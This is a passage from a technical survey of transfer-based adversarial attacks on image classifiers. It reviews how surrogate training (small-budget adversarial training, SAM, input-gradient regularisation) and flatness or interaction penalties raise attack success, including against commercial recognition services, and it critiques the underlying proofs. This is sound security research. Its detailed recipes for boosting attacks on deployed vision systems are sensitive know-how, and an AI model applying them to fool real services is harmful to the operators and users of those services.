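Dbouk and Shanbhag built an attack that targets the members one after another. Against TRS models in this random arrangement, it beat the standard attack by a large margin, and none of the models was robust on its own. They did not test the ordinary TRS ensemble, in which all members classify every input together, so their result does not contradict its published figures. But the low transfer between its members offers no protection once an attacker can tell, or guess, which member will classify the input.

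## Which training choices make a good surrogate model?

An attacker usually cannot change the target but can train the surrogate however they like. That training affects both the surrogate's smoothness and how well its gradients align with the target's, and some choices improve one but worsen the other. Adversarial training, the clearest example, makes a surrogate better when the training perturbations are small and worse when they are large.

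### Small and large training budgets

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon trained surrogates to resist only very small perturbations. They found that targeted adversarial examples made on these surrogates transferred substantially better, even between convolutional networks and transformers.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, tried to explain why a little robustness helps and a lot does not. They trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 surrogates on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In adversarial training, the network minimises the worst loss within a training budget around each image:

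$$L_{\text{adv}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon_{\text{train}}}\ell(x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

As $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ grew, the attack success rate on other models first rose and then fell. The researchers saw the same pattern when they sent ImageNette examples to Alibaba's commercial image-recognition service. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, examples from a surrogate without adversarial training succeeded 18.6% of the time. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon_{\text{train}} = 1$ raised this to 35.0%, while $\varepsilon_{\text{train}} = 5$ lowered it to 15.6%. When the pixel limit was 16/255, the three rates were 52.2%, 82.6% and 60.0%. Training with $\varepsilon_{\text{train}} = 5$ was therefore worse than no adversarial training for the weaker attack but better for the stronger one.

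### Smoother models, less similar gradients

The explanation that Zhang and colleagues give is that adversarial training keeps making the surrogate smoother while pulling its gradients away from the target's. They measure smoothness by the curvature of the loss at the data points:

$$\sigma_F=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\sigma(\nabla_x^2\ell_F(x,y))\big].$$

Here $\nabla_x^2\ell_F$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, and $\sigma(\cdot)$ is its dominant eigenvalue, the curvature in the direction where the gradient changes fastest. A smaller $\sigma_F$ means a smoother model. In the earlier two-pixel example with the loss $x_2+50x_1^2$, $\sigma_F$ is 100. We can estimate $\sigma_F$ from a sample of images, unlike the constant $\beta$ in *TRS*, which has to hold for every pair of inputs and so can't be measured properly for a trained network.

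Adversarial training lowers the curvature because it adds the extra loss from the worst perturbation to the ordinary loss, and that extra loss grows with curvature. If the training image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero and the extra loss is about $\tfrac12\sigma\varepsilon_{\text{train}}^2$, where $\sigma$ is the curvature and $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the training budget. With a curvature of 100, a budget of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss and a budget of 0.2 adds 2, so larger budgets penalise curvature much more heavily.

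The loss of gradient similarity needs a different argument. Zhang and colleagues assume that natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. Perturbed training images can lie off this surface, and a larger budget leaves more room for them to do so. The surrogate then learns from a distribution $D'$ that differs from the target's distribution $D$. They hypothesise that, if the two distributions are far enough apart,

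$$\mathbb E_D[\cos\theta(F_{D'},G_D)]<\mathbb E_D[\cos\theta(F_D,G_D)]$$

is likely to hold, where the subscript on each model gives the distribution it learned from.

Their measurements match this account. Curvature dropped steeply at small training budgets, then levelled off because the models were already very smooth, while gradient similarity fell gradually throughout. A small budget therefore made the models much smoother with little loss of gradient similarity, and raising it further only reduced the similarity.

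### The revised lower bound

Zhang and colleagues also put their local measure of smoothness into the lower bound from *TRS*. Let $\alpha$ be as before, $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$ the models' clean error rates, and $\underline S$ the lowest gradient similarity at any data point with its true label. For an untargeted attack with the $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$, their proof gives

$$\Pr(T_r=1)\ge(1-\alpha)-(\gamma_F+\gamma_G)-\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)-c_F(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_G}-\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_G}\sqrt{2-2\underline S},$$

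$$c_F=\min_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\ne y}\ell_F(x+\delta,y')-\ell_F(x,y)-\overline\sigma_F\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_F(x,y)\|_2},$$

$$c_G=\max_{(x,y)}\frac{\min_{y'\ne y}\ell_G(x+\delta,y')-\ell_G(x,y)+\overline\sigma_G\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_x\ell_G(x,y)\|_2},$$

where $\overline\sigma$ is the largest curvature at any data point. (The theorem as printed in the body of the paper has lost a term, and its first fraction divides a probability by a length. The formula here comes from the last two steps of the proof, which the researchers had corrected after a reader found an error in the original.)

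A smoother surrogate has a smaller $\overline\sigma_F$, which raises $c_F$ and therefore the bound. More similar gradients also raise the bound, as in *TRS*. The theorem thus motivates smoothness and gradient similarity as factors, but it doesn't prove that either causes transfer. The bound can exceed zero only when transfer is already complete, for the same reason as the untargeted bound in *TRS*.

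The local definition also leaves a gap in the proof that *TRS* did not have. The proof needs to bound the curvature at some point between the clean image and the perturbed one, but $\overline\sigma$ bounds it only at the clean images. A network could be smooth at every data point but rough a short distance away. The case for the trade-off therefore depends on the experiments.

### Augmentation and regularisation

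If one shift in the training distribution reduces gradient similarity, other shifts should too. Zhang and colleagues tested four common kinds of data augmentation. Mixup blends two images and their labels, Cutmix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the patch's area, and Cutout masks a random region. Label smoothing changes only the labels, moving some of the probability from the correct label to the others.

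Cutout, label smoothing, Cutmix and Mixup all lowered similarity on CIFAR-10. The mean cosine between an ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate and an ordinary VGG-16 target was 0.141. It fell to 0.103 with Cutout, 0.047 with label smoothing, 0.036 with Cutmix and 0.035 with Mixup. Adversarial training with a small budget hardly changed it (0.139). On ImageNette, where the researchers started from networks already trained on ImageNet, Cutout made no clear difference and the other three again lowered similarity.

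These results support the general hypothesis about distribution shift better than the part about off-manifold images. Label smoothing reduced similarity by two-thirds without changing any images. Cutout reduced it much less, even though it changes images a great deal and, like adversarial training, keeps their labels. The researchers also did not measure how far their adversarial training images lay from the manifold, so the off-manifold mechanism remains a conjecture.

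They then looked for ways to make a surrogate smoother without changing the data, and tried four regularisers. Input gradient regularisation adds $\lambda\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2$ to the training loss, and input Jacobian regularisation adds $\lambda\|\nabla_x f\|_F$, the size of the derivatives of all the label scores. The other two work on the parameters $\theta$. Explicit gradient regularisation adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\nabla_\theta L\|^2$, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss:

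$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\hat\theta-\theta\|_2\le\rho}L(\hat\theta).$$

All four generally made the models smoother, the two input regularisers by much more than the two that act on the parameters.

The table gives untargeted attack success rates on VGG-16 with an attack budget of 8/255, averaged over three random seeds. The augmentations are at their strongest setting. The last column is the difference between training and test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, for one seed.

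| Surrogate's training | Success, CIFAR-10 | Success, ImageNette | Accuracy gap, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 28.7% | 5.60 |
| Mixup | 27.6% | 11.5% | 3.87 |
| Cutmix | 15.7% | 8.9% | 4.06 |
| Cutout | 53.1% | 25.1% | 4.21 |
| Label smoothing | 46.8% | 9.1% | 5.65 |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 52.1% | 5.70 |
| Input gradient | 93.2% | 62.5% | 7.24 |
| Input Jacobian | 91.3% | 68.5% | 5.54 |
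| Explicit gradient | 87.1% | 33.3% | 7.17 |
| SAM | 94.1% | 58.7% | 4.80 |
| SAM and input gradient | 95.5% | 72.5% | 7.15 |
| SAM and input Jacobian | 96.6% | 76.6% | 4.84 |

Smoothness alone does not correctly rank these surrogates by how well their attacks transfer. Label smoothing made the models smoother on both datasets, but their attacks transferred worse. On CIFAR-10, SAM beat input gradient regularisation in 23 of 24 comparisons, even though it produced rougher models. On ImageNette, SAM lost to input Jacobian regularisation in all 24. In 2018, *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* attributed poor transfer to local roughness in the loss surface. Demontis and colleagues also found that strongly regularised surrogates did better on average. Both findings hold only as tendencies, not as general rules.

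SAM seems to help by making the surrogate more similar to the target model. It raised the surrogate's cosine similarity with VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.196, and combining it with input Jacobian regularisation raised the figure to 0.219. The distribution-shift hypothesis doesn't predict this, because SAM trains on the same data as the ordinary surrogate. Zhang and colleagues speculate that a SAM model behaves like an average over many possible models, and that attacking it therefore resembles attacking an ensemble.

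An attacker can find a good combination of training methods without access to the target, by comparing surrogates with each other. Researchers trained surrogates of a single architecture in different ways and compared their gradients. The gradients of surrogates trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) aligned better than those of ordinary surrogates with the gradients from every other kind of training. Input regularisers gave the best smoothness, so the researchers combined them with SAM. The combinations did best on both datasets in most of the comparisons. They also helped with targeted attacks, which usually transfer poorly. On ImageNette, the targeted success rate against VGG-16 rose from 10.4% with an ordinary surrogate to 50.0% with SAM and input Jacobian regularisation.

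The gains against commercial services varied. SAM with input gradient regularisation raised the untargeted success rate at 8/255 from 18.6% to 55.8% on Alibaba's service, but only from 9.4% to 11.0% on Amazon's. The researchers still take their results on these services as evidence against a large 2022 study of commercial services, in which Mao and colleagues concluded that neither adversarial training nor augmentation was strongly related to transfer.

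The same reasoning may explain why vision transformers tend to be poor surrogates. Transformers are hard to train, so their developers usually rely on large-scale pre-training and strong augmentation, including Mixup. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ViT-B/16 with one trained from scratch with SAM. The SAM version was less accurate on ImageNet (80.2% against 84.5%), but its examples transferred better to every convolutional target, with success on DenseNet-121 rising from 37.6% to 69.9%. The two models also differ in pre-training and augmentation, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is due to SAM. The result also concerns transformers only as surrogates, and doesn't explain why attacks made on convolutional networks so often fail against a transformer.

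### How much do the two factors account for?

Zhang and colleagues used linear regression to predict the attack success rate from smoothness and gradient similarity, fitting each target and attack budget separately. The two factors explained 77% to 92% of the variation on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and the attack's success rate against the surrogate itself raised these shares by at most about five percentage points. Accuracy alone correlated only weakly with transfer (−0.26 to 0.29). This fits the earlier finding that a surrogate need not be accurate, although all the surrogates here were fairly accurate.

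Similarity was usually the stronger predictor. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, its correlation with transfer was 0.92, so it explained about 85% of the variation by itself, and smoothness added only six percentage points. With larger attack budgets, similarity tended to predict transfer less well and smoothness better. For DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, the correlation for similarity fell from 0.88 at 4/255 to 0.59 at 16/255, while the one for smoothness rose from 0.42 to 0.70. We would expect this shift from the Taylor expansion in the previous section. It was weaker on ImageNette, and absent for some targets.

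Adversarial training can make a surrogate less effective when perturbations are small, partly because extra smoothness helps little over a short step. At a perturbation size of 4/255, examples from adversarially trained surrogates fooled DenseNet-121 on 65.3% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 70.7% for ordinary surrogates. At 16/255, both rates were 98.6%.

Within each regression, only the surrogate's training varies, while the target, the attack budget and the surrogate's architecture stay the same. The percentages therefore do not show how well the two factors explain the difference between convolutional and transformer targets, or why one image's adversarial version transfers and another's does not. They also describe the models the researchers used to fit the regressions. An attacker could not compute similarity, because that requires the target's gradients, which the attacker lacks.

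A surrogate whose gradients are more similar to the target's can still transfer worse. The mean gradient cosine between a ResNet-18 surrogate and a Mixup-trained VGG-16 target was 0.160 when the surrogate was also trained with Mixup, and 0.038 when it was trained ordinarily. By the first-order formula, the Mixup surrogate should have done much better, but it fooled Mixup-trained targets only 54.4% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the ordinary surrogate. This may be because Mixup mostly made models rougher on CIFAR-10, though the researchers did not test that explanation for this pair.

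### Does a surrogate that generalises better transfer better?

Training methods that reduce overfitting might make better surrogates, since an overfitted network has peculiarities that no other network shares. Wang and Farnia (2023), in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, give a theoretical argument for this. They treat the surrogate as a rule that turns any labelled image into a perturbation, by maximising the surrogate's loss minus a penalty on the perturbation's size. They then prove bounds on the difference between the transfer rates on the surrogate's training images and on new images. In their experiments, transfer improved with early stopping and with Lipschitz regularisation, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input.

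Zhang and colleagues object that the augmentations with the smallest gaps between training and test accuracy produced the worst surrogates. The CIFAR-10 results in the table support this. Strong Mixup and Cutmix had the two smallest gaps and the two lowest success rates, while input gradient regularisation had the largest gap and one of the highest success rates. The gap is a poor measure of overfitting on ImageNette, where the network trained with strong Cutmix had 82.5% accuracy in training and 97.7% on test images, presumably because the training figure counts blended images. The CIFAR-10 figures refute a general rule that a smaller accuracy gap means better transfer, but they don't support the opposite rule, since SAM had a smaller gap than ordinary training and transferred far better.

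However, Wang and Farnia's theorem bounds how much worse the attack transfers on new images than on training images, whereas Zhang and colleagues measure how much worse the surrogate classifies new images. A surrogate could classify new images nearly as well as training images and still produce perturbations that fool no other model.

Even if the bound holds, it limits the gap between the transfer rates on training and new images but constrains the rates themselves very little. Suppose that one surrogate's attacks succeed on 30% of both training and new images, and another's succeed on 90% of training images and 80% of new ones. The gap is zero for the first and ten percentage points for the second, but an attacker would choose the second. A small gap is useful only if the transfer rate on the training images is already high, which the bound doesn't guarantee.

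The two sets of experiments are easier to reconcile than the two claims. Zhang and colleagues point out that limiting the norms of a network's weight matrices, as Wang and Farnia do, also limits the length of its input gradients. This should make the surrogate smoother, which might improve transfer regardless of what happens to its accuracy gap. On this reading, Lipschitz regularisation improves both generalisation and transfer, while Mixup improves only generalisation.

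Yao and colleagues use "generalise" in a third sense. In their analogy, the adversarial example corresponds to the trained model, and the surrogates correspond to its training data. The example "generalises" if it also fools models that were not used to make it. Their analogy describes transfer itself, whichever images the surrogate was trained on, so the other two results neither confirm nor refute it.

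### Adversarially trained surrogates in 2025

In *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025), Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa tested adversarially trained surrogates more broadly. They trained 36 architectures on ImageNet with a form of adversarial training that takes little compute and allows changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. To test transfer, they used four small architectures as surrogates (DenseNet-121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They attacked 2,000 images with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, using a method that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the input. The table shows the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means better transfer.

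| Images | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Attacked with ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Attacked with adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Examples made with adversarially trained surrogates, which have learned to resist attacks, fooled both kinds of target more often than examples made with ordinary surrogates. The advantage was about six percentage points against ordinary targets and 35 against adversarially trained ones.

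The trade-off can account for this pattern, although Awad and colleagues did not measure smoothness or gradient similarity. When the surrogate and target have both had adversarial training, their training distributions have shifted in the same way, so the surrogate gains smoothness without losing alignment. Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 data are consistent with this explanation. Mean gradient cosine similarity with an adversarially trained VGG-16 was 0.131 for an ordinary surrogate and 0.178 for an adversarially trained one. Against targets with a training budget of 0.05, attacks from an ordinary surrogate succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 69.6% for attacks from a surrogate trained like the target.

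The exceptions fit as well. Ordinary surrogates did better in five of the 32 pairings with ordinary targets. Three of the five joined members of the same family, such as DenseNet-121 with DenseNet-201, and a fourth joined EfficientNet-B0 with MobileNetV3, which borrows parts of EfficientNet's design. Gradients within a family are probably well aligned already, so adversarial training has more alignment to lose. (The fifth exception, DenseNet-121 with EfficientNet-B7, was a difference of only 1.4 points.)

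Awad and colleagues prefer another explanation, that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an image. They scored each pixel's contribution to the output. In a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and background. Their evidence is a few such pictures. Even if they are right, shared features would be one way for the networks' gradients to become similar.

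Awad and colleagues used only one training budget, so their study cannot show the harmful half of the effect. It is also unclear where that budget lies on Zhang and colleagues' curve. A change of 2/255 in every value of a 224 × 224 colour image has an $\ell_2$ length of about 3, and Zhang and colleagues tried training budgets from 0.05 to 5 on images of that size. By that measure, Awad and colleagues' budget was fairly large.

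## Do the many attack methods that improve transfer work for one reason?

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute the perturbation once an attacker has chosen a surrogate. Some methods steady the gradient by averaging it over earlier steps (momentum) or over noisy copies of the image, which reduces the influence of oddities at any one point of the surrogate's loss surface. Others resize, pad or shift the image at random before each gradient computation, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of the image. A third group changes the objective, either to disrupt the features in one of the surrogate's middle layers or to find a whole region where the loss is high, instead of only raising the loss. Still others change how the gradient travels back through the surrogate, for example by giving more weight to the connections that skip layers.

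Each method was introduced with its own intuition for why it works, but there are two main proposals for what the methods have in common. One is that they make the parts of a perturbation depend less on each other. The other is that they find flatter regions of the loss.

### Interaction between the parts of a perturbation

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, treat an attack as a cooperative game. The players are perturbation units, which are the changes to single pixels or, to save computation, to larger regions of the image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, extended the theory. In their version, the reward for a set $S$ of units is the rise in the surrogate's loss when the attacker applies only those units:

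$$v(S)=\ell(x+\delta^{(S)},y)-\ell(x,y).$$

The interaction between units $a$ and $b$ is the extra reward from using them together:

$$I_{ab}=\mathbb E_S\big[v(S\cup\{a,b\})-v(S\cup\{a\})-v(S\cup\{b\})+v(S)\big].$$

The average is over sets $S$ of the other units, with equal weight for each set size. Suppose there are only two units. Each raises the loss by 1 on its own, and together they raise it by 3. The interaction is $3-1-1=1$. It would be 0 if together they raised the loss by 2, and −0.5 if they raised it by 1.5. A positive interaction might arise when two units are parts of the same edge in the image, and the edge has an effect only when complete.

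The hypothesis is that perturbations with large interactions transfer worse because they overfit to the surrogate model. A perturbation whose parts all rely on each other probably exploits something peculiar to that model.

It started from a comparison of one-step and multi-step attacks. Both papers prove, in a simplified setting, that many small steps produce larger interactions than one big step. Earlier work had found that multi-step attacks often transfer worse. In the 2026 benchmark, for instance, adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 more often when they came from FGSM, a one-step attack, than from the basic ten-step attack.

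The proof shows where the interactions come from. If the loss is quadratic around the image, with Hessian $H$, then $I_{ab}=\delta_aH_{ab}\delta_b$, and the sum over all pairs is

$$\sum_{a,b}I_{ab}=\delta^\top H\delta,$$

which is the curvature of the surrogate's loss along the perturbation, multiplied by the perturbation's squared length. A multi-step attack recomputes the gradient as it goes, and the gradient grows fastest in the directions of high curvature, so the attack turns towards them.

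For instance, suppose the gradient is (1, 1) and the curvature is 2 in one direction and 0 in the other. A single step of size 1 gives the perturbation (1, 1) and a total interaction of 2. Many tiny steps with the same total size give about (3.19, 1), and the interaction rises to about 20. Most of that increase comes from the perturbation being longer, but if we shrink it to the length of the single step, the interaction is still about 3.6.

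The sum in this formula includes each unit's interaction with itself, which the experiments leave out. The difference can be large. In the earlier two-pixel example with the loss $x_2+50x_1^2$, the perturbation (0.1, 0) has $\delta^\top H\delta=1$, but its measured interaction is 0 because it changes only one pixel. The theorems therefore cover all the curvature along a perturbation, while the experiments measure only the part that links different regions. This is why the experiments can find negative interactions even though *Proving Common Mechanisms* proves that the total is never negative.

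### From one comparison to twelve methods

Wang, Ren and colleagues describe the link between interaction and transfer as "partially" proved. *Proving Common Mechanisms* claims a full proof, half of it mathematical and half informal.

The mathematical half is a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a single-step attack has smaller interactions when the surrogate spreads its probability more evenly over the wrong labels. The informal half is an argument that this evenness also helps the attack transfer. Suppose the surrogate ranks "cat" first and "dog" second for a picture of a cat. The attack will push the picture towards "dog", which is little use against a target that ranks "horse" second. If no wrong label stands out, the attack mostly makes "cat" less likely, which should work on any target.

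This assumes that networks usually disagree about the second-best label. That is plausible for ImageNet's thousand classes, but less so for digits, where Goodfellow and colleagues found that fooled models often agree on the wrong label. The paper itself calls the mathematical analysis of transfer "an ill-defined problem", because the attacker knows nothing about how the surrogate and target differ. No theorem in it bounds the loss or error rate of a target model.

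The paper then argues that twelve methods produce smaller interactions than an ordinary multi-step attack (or, for two of them, than the same attack without the method). It states formal propositions for eight of them, including momentum, averaging over noisy copies, adversarially trained surrogates and RAP (an attack that searches for flat regions). The argument for the other four is looser. For example, one method replaces the surrogate's deep upper layers with a small two-layer network, and the paper argues that a shallower network is more linear and so probably has less curvature.

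The paper's survey table also lists three methods that are not among the twelve. Two of them, random resizing with padding and random shifting, are the best-known input transformations, so omitting them from the proofs leaves a sizeable gap in a unified account.

All the propositions assume that the loss is quadratic and that the perturbation does not significantly change which of the network's units are active. They also ignore the limit on how far each pixel may change. The assumption about active units is, in effect, that the attack stays within one linear piece of the network, which *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* had already found to be untrue.

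In at least one case, these assumptions make the result nearly empty. LinBP is an attack that computes gradients as if the network's activation functions were linear. The proposition about it compares perturbations of equal length on a surrogate with two classes. If the active units don't change, the surrogate's score is a weighted sum of the pixels with some weights $w$. Writing $p$ for the probability of the true class, we get

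$$\delta^\top H\delta=p(1-p)\,(w^\top\delta)^2.$$

The ordinary multi-step attack moves exactly along $w$, which gives the largest interaction possible for a perturbation of a given length. LinBP therefore can't have a larger interaction at that length, but neither can any other perturbation, including random noise. In this setting, a smaller interaction only means that the attack on the surrogate is weaker.

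### Does low interaction cause transfer?

To test the correlation, the researchers made perturbations on two ResNets and two DenseNets and tested them on the networks of the other family. They varied how strongly the attack penalised large perturbations, but stopped every attack at the same $\ell_2$ length. For every surrogate-target pair they plotted, lower average interaction on the surrogate went with a larger shift in the target's scores towards a wrong label. The 2022 version used 50 ImageNet images. Each plotted point is an average over all the images for one attack setting, so the correlation shows which settings transfer better, but not which images' adversarial versions will transfer, which Katzir and Elovici found so hard to predict.

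In their more informative experiment, the attacker penalises the interactions directly, by maximising the surrogate's loss minus $\lambda$ times the average interaction between the cells of a 16 × 16 grid. The table shows success rates from *Proving Common Mechanisms* for attacks that change each pixel by up to 16/255, on 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Surrogate | Target | Ordinary attack | With interaction penalty |
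|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 | 59.2% | 84.7% |
| VGG-16 | Inception-v4 | 49.3% | 68.6% |
| DenseNet-201 | Inception-v4 | 36.5% | 63.7% |
| AlexNet | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 18.6% | 29.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 9.8% | 26.5% |

These are large gains, and success rose further as $\lambda$ increased. The penalty also helped most of the stronger attacks it was added to, with a few exceptions where success was already high. For example, adding it to an attack that favours skip connections lowered success from 98.0% to 94.3% when examples made on DenseNet-121 were tested on DenseNet-201. None of the targets was a transformer.

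It's tempting to conclude that low interaction causes transfer, but the penalty changes more than the interaction. If $\Omega$ is the set of all $n$ units, the average interaction can be written as

$$\mathbb E_{a,b}[I_{ab}]=\frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb E_a\big[v(\Omega)-v(\Omega\setminus\{a\})-v(\{a\})+v(\emptyset)\big].$$

The penalty favors a higher $v(\{a\})$, the effect of each region by itself, and a higher $v(\Omega\setminus\{a\})$, the effect of the perturbation with one region missing. It therefore favors a perturbation that still works with parts removed. This resembles attacking many altered versions of the image, as the random transformations do, and the penalty might help for the same reason.

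In both papers, the researchers also made perturbations with the interaction penalty alone, without the usual loss, and these still had what they call moderate transferability. They suggest that such perturbations disrupt the patterns the network uses to recognise the image. A simpler possible explanation is that the penalty already rewards raising the loss, one region at a time.

Low interaction is not enough for transfer. Wang, Ren and colleagues found that random noise usually has smaller interactions than a multi-step attack of the same size, even though noise is the baseline that any attack is supposed to beat. Adversarially trained surrogates are a less trivial counterexample. *Proving Common Mechanisms* proves that they give smaller interactions than ordinary surrogates, however large the training budget. Yet in the 2023 experiments by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, surrogates with a large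 training budget sometimes transferred worse than ordinary ones, despite being smoother. Their gradients had become less similar to those of other models, which interaction does not measure because it depends only on the surrogate.

The penalty experiments are still good evidence that perturbations tend to transfer better when their parts interact less. But *Proving Common Mechanisms* also claims that reduced interaction is the essential reason the methods work, and that doesn't follow from the experiments.

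### Why a flat maximum might survive a change of model

The case for flatness starts from an analogy with training. A network's loss surface on new data is roughly its training loss surface, slightly shifted. Parameters in a wide valley still have a low loss after the shift, while those in a narrow one may not. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which the previous section described as a way to train surrogates, uses the same idea. An attacker changes the adversarial example instead of the parameters, and looks for a high plateau instead of a low valley, so that the loss stays high when the surrogate's surface is replaced by the target's.

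Suppose the surrogate's loss has two peaks. One reaches 5 but drops by 10 per unit of distance, and the other reaches only 4 but drops by 1. If the target's loss surface is the same but shifted sideways by 0.3, an example at the sharp peak has a loss of 2 on the target and an example at the flat peak has a loss of 3.7, so the attacker should choose the flat peak even though it is lower on the surrogate.

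RAP, short for reverse adversarial perturbation, turns this into an objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon_r}\;\ell(x+\delta+r,y).$$

It looks for an example whose lowest-loss neighbour still has a high loss. PGN, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), instead penalises the length of the gradient near the example. Its paper reports better transfer but states that no theory explained why flatness should help. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), which introduced another flatness-based attack, also states that this theory was missing.

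If the target's loss surface is a shifted copy of the surrogate's, the explanation is simple. The target's loss at the example equals the surrogate's loss at some nearby point, and flatness limits how low that can be. Whether two trained networks differ only by a shift is an open question. A convolutional network and a transformer could have their peaks in quite different places, and then the target may not have high loss where the surrogate has a plateau.

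### Fan and colleagues' bound

Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory* (2024), challenge the belief that flatter examples necessarily transfer better. They start by splitting the target's loss into two parts:

$$\ell_G(x+\delta)=\ell_F(x+\delta)+D(x+\delta),\qquad D=\ell_G-\ell_F,$$

where $F$ is the surrogate and $G$ the target. The loss on the surrogate is the local effectiveness of the attack, and $D$ is the transfer-related loss, meaning the change on moving to the target. An example that reaches a loss of 5 on the surrogate and 2 on the target has $D=-3$. The split is true by definition. The theorem then bounds the size of $D$:

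$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E[D(x+\delta)^2]\le{}&\mathbb E\big[D(x)^2+C\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big]\\&+(1+C)\,\mathbb E\big[\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla\log F(x+\delta)\|^2\big]\\&+2\,\mathbb E\Big[\|\delta\|^2\sum_i\big|\nabla^2\log F(x+\delta)_{ii}\big|\Big].\end{aligned}$$

$F(x+\delta)$ is the probability that the surrogate gives to the true label, and $C$ is a constant of at most 1. The top line measures how much the two models differ on the clean image. The middle line depends on the slope of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial example, and the bottom line depends on the curvature of that loss at the same point.

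Two of the theorem's five assumptions limit the probability density of natural images and its gradient. The other three are that an adversarial example is less likely to occur in nature than the clean image, that its loss is at least as high on the surrogate as on the target, and that the surrogate resembles a ResNet with piecewise linear activations. The assumption about the losses is not always safe, since FGSM examples from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 more often than they fooled ResNet-50 itself in the 2026 benchmark.

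Fan and colleagues use "flatness" to mean a small slope, so they conclude from the curvature term that flatness alone is not enough. Their example is the function $\sin(x^2)$. At $x\approx1.25$ its slope is zero but its second derivative is about −6.3, so an attacker who minimised only the slope could stop there while the bound was still large.

This is a fair criticism of measuring flatness by the gradient at a single point, but it applies less to the idea behind RAP, which is that flatness is a property of a neighbourhood. The peak at 1.25 is not flat in that sense, since moving 0.3 to the right lowers the function from 1 to about 0.67. Curvature is part of what makes a neighbourhood flat or steep, so the only term in the bound that is separate from flatness is the difference between the models.

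An upper bound also cannot show that flatness fails to help, because even if the bound is large when the slope is small, the actual change in loss could be small.

The proof has problems of its own. To obtain $C$, it assumes that natural images become more probable, or at least no less so, in the direction of the perturbation, which conflicts with the assumption that adversarial examples are less probable than clean ones. The theorem also includes a lower bound on the target's loss,

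$$\ell_G(x+\delta)^2\ge\big|\,\ell_F(x+\delta)^2-K\,\big|,$$

where $K$ is the right-hand side of the first bound. The paper gives no proof of this, and it doesn't follow. If the surrogate's loss is 3 and the target's is 2, then $D^2=1$ and $K$ could be 1, but the inequality would require 4 to be at least 8. What does follow from $D^2\le K$ is that the target's loss is at least $3-1=2$.

Even a repaired version would not help much in predicting transfer to particular targets. Fan and colleagues expect the model-difference term to be modest because both models usually do well on clean images, and they infer that a surrogate only needs to match the target's predictions closely on those images. The other two terms depend only on the surrogate, so the bound for a given attack would be about the same for any two accurate targets. But in the 2026 benchmark, attacks made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16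 far more often than ViT. The models must differ much more at the adversarial examples than their behaviour on clean images suggests.

The theory did lead to a strong attack, Fan and colleagues' TPA. It maximises the surrogate's loss while penalising the average gradient length at random points around the adversarial example, which keeps both slope and curvature low. They tested it on 10,000 ImageNet images, changing each pixel by up to 16/255. From a ResNet-50 surrogate, TPA fooled ViT 93.5% of the time, compared with 62.6% for RAP and 82.3% for BSR, which shuffles and rotates blocks of the image. For targeted attacks on ViT, TPA succeeded 13.4% of the time and RAP 7.3%.

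TPA is a more thorough flatness method than a penalty on the slope at one point, so its success supports flatness in the neighbourhood sense. As the weight of the penalty increased, success first rose and then fell, because too much weight leaves the attack in a flat region where the loss isn't high. That fits the split into local effectiveness and transfer-related loss. However, the comparison did not include PGN or another attack that penalises gradient length, so it doesn't show how much controlling the curvature adds.

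### Deceptive flatness

In November 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, argued that existing attacks can settle in places that look flat but have steep drops nearby. They use two measures of flatness around an adversarial example $x'$. The zeroth-order measure is the largest drop in the surrogate's loss within a radius $\xi$, and the first-order measure is the steepest slope there, multiplied by the radius:

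$$\Psi_0=\max_{\|u\|\le\xi}\big[\ell_F(x')-\ell_F(x'+u)\big],\qquad \Psi_1=\xi\max_{\|u\|\le\xi}\|\nabla\ell_F(x'+u)\|_2.$$

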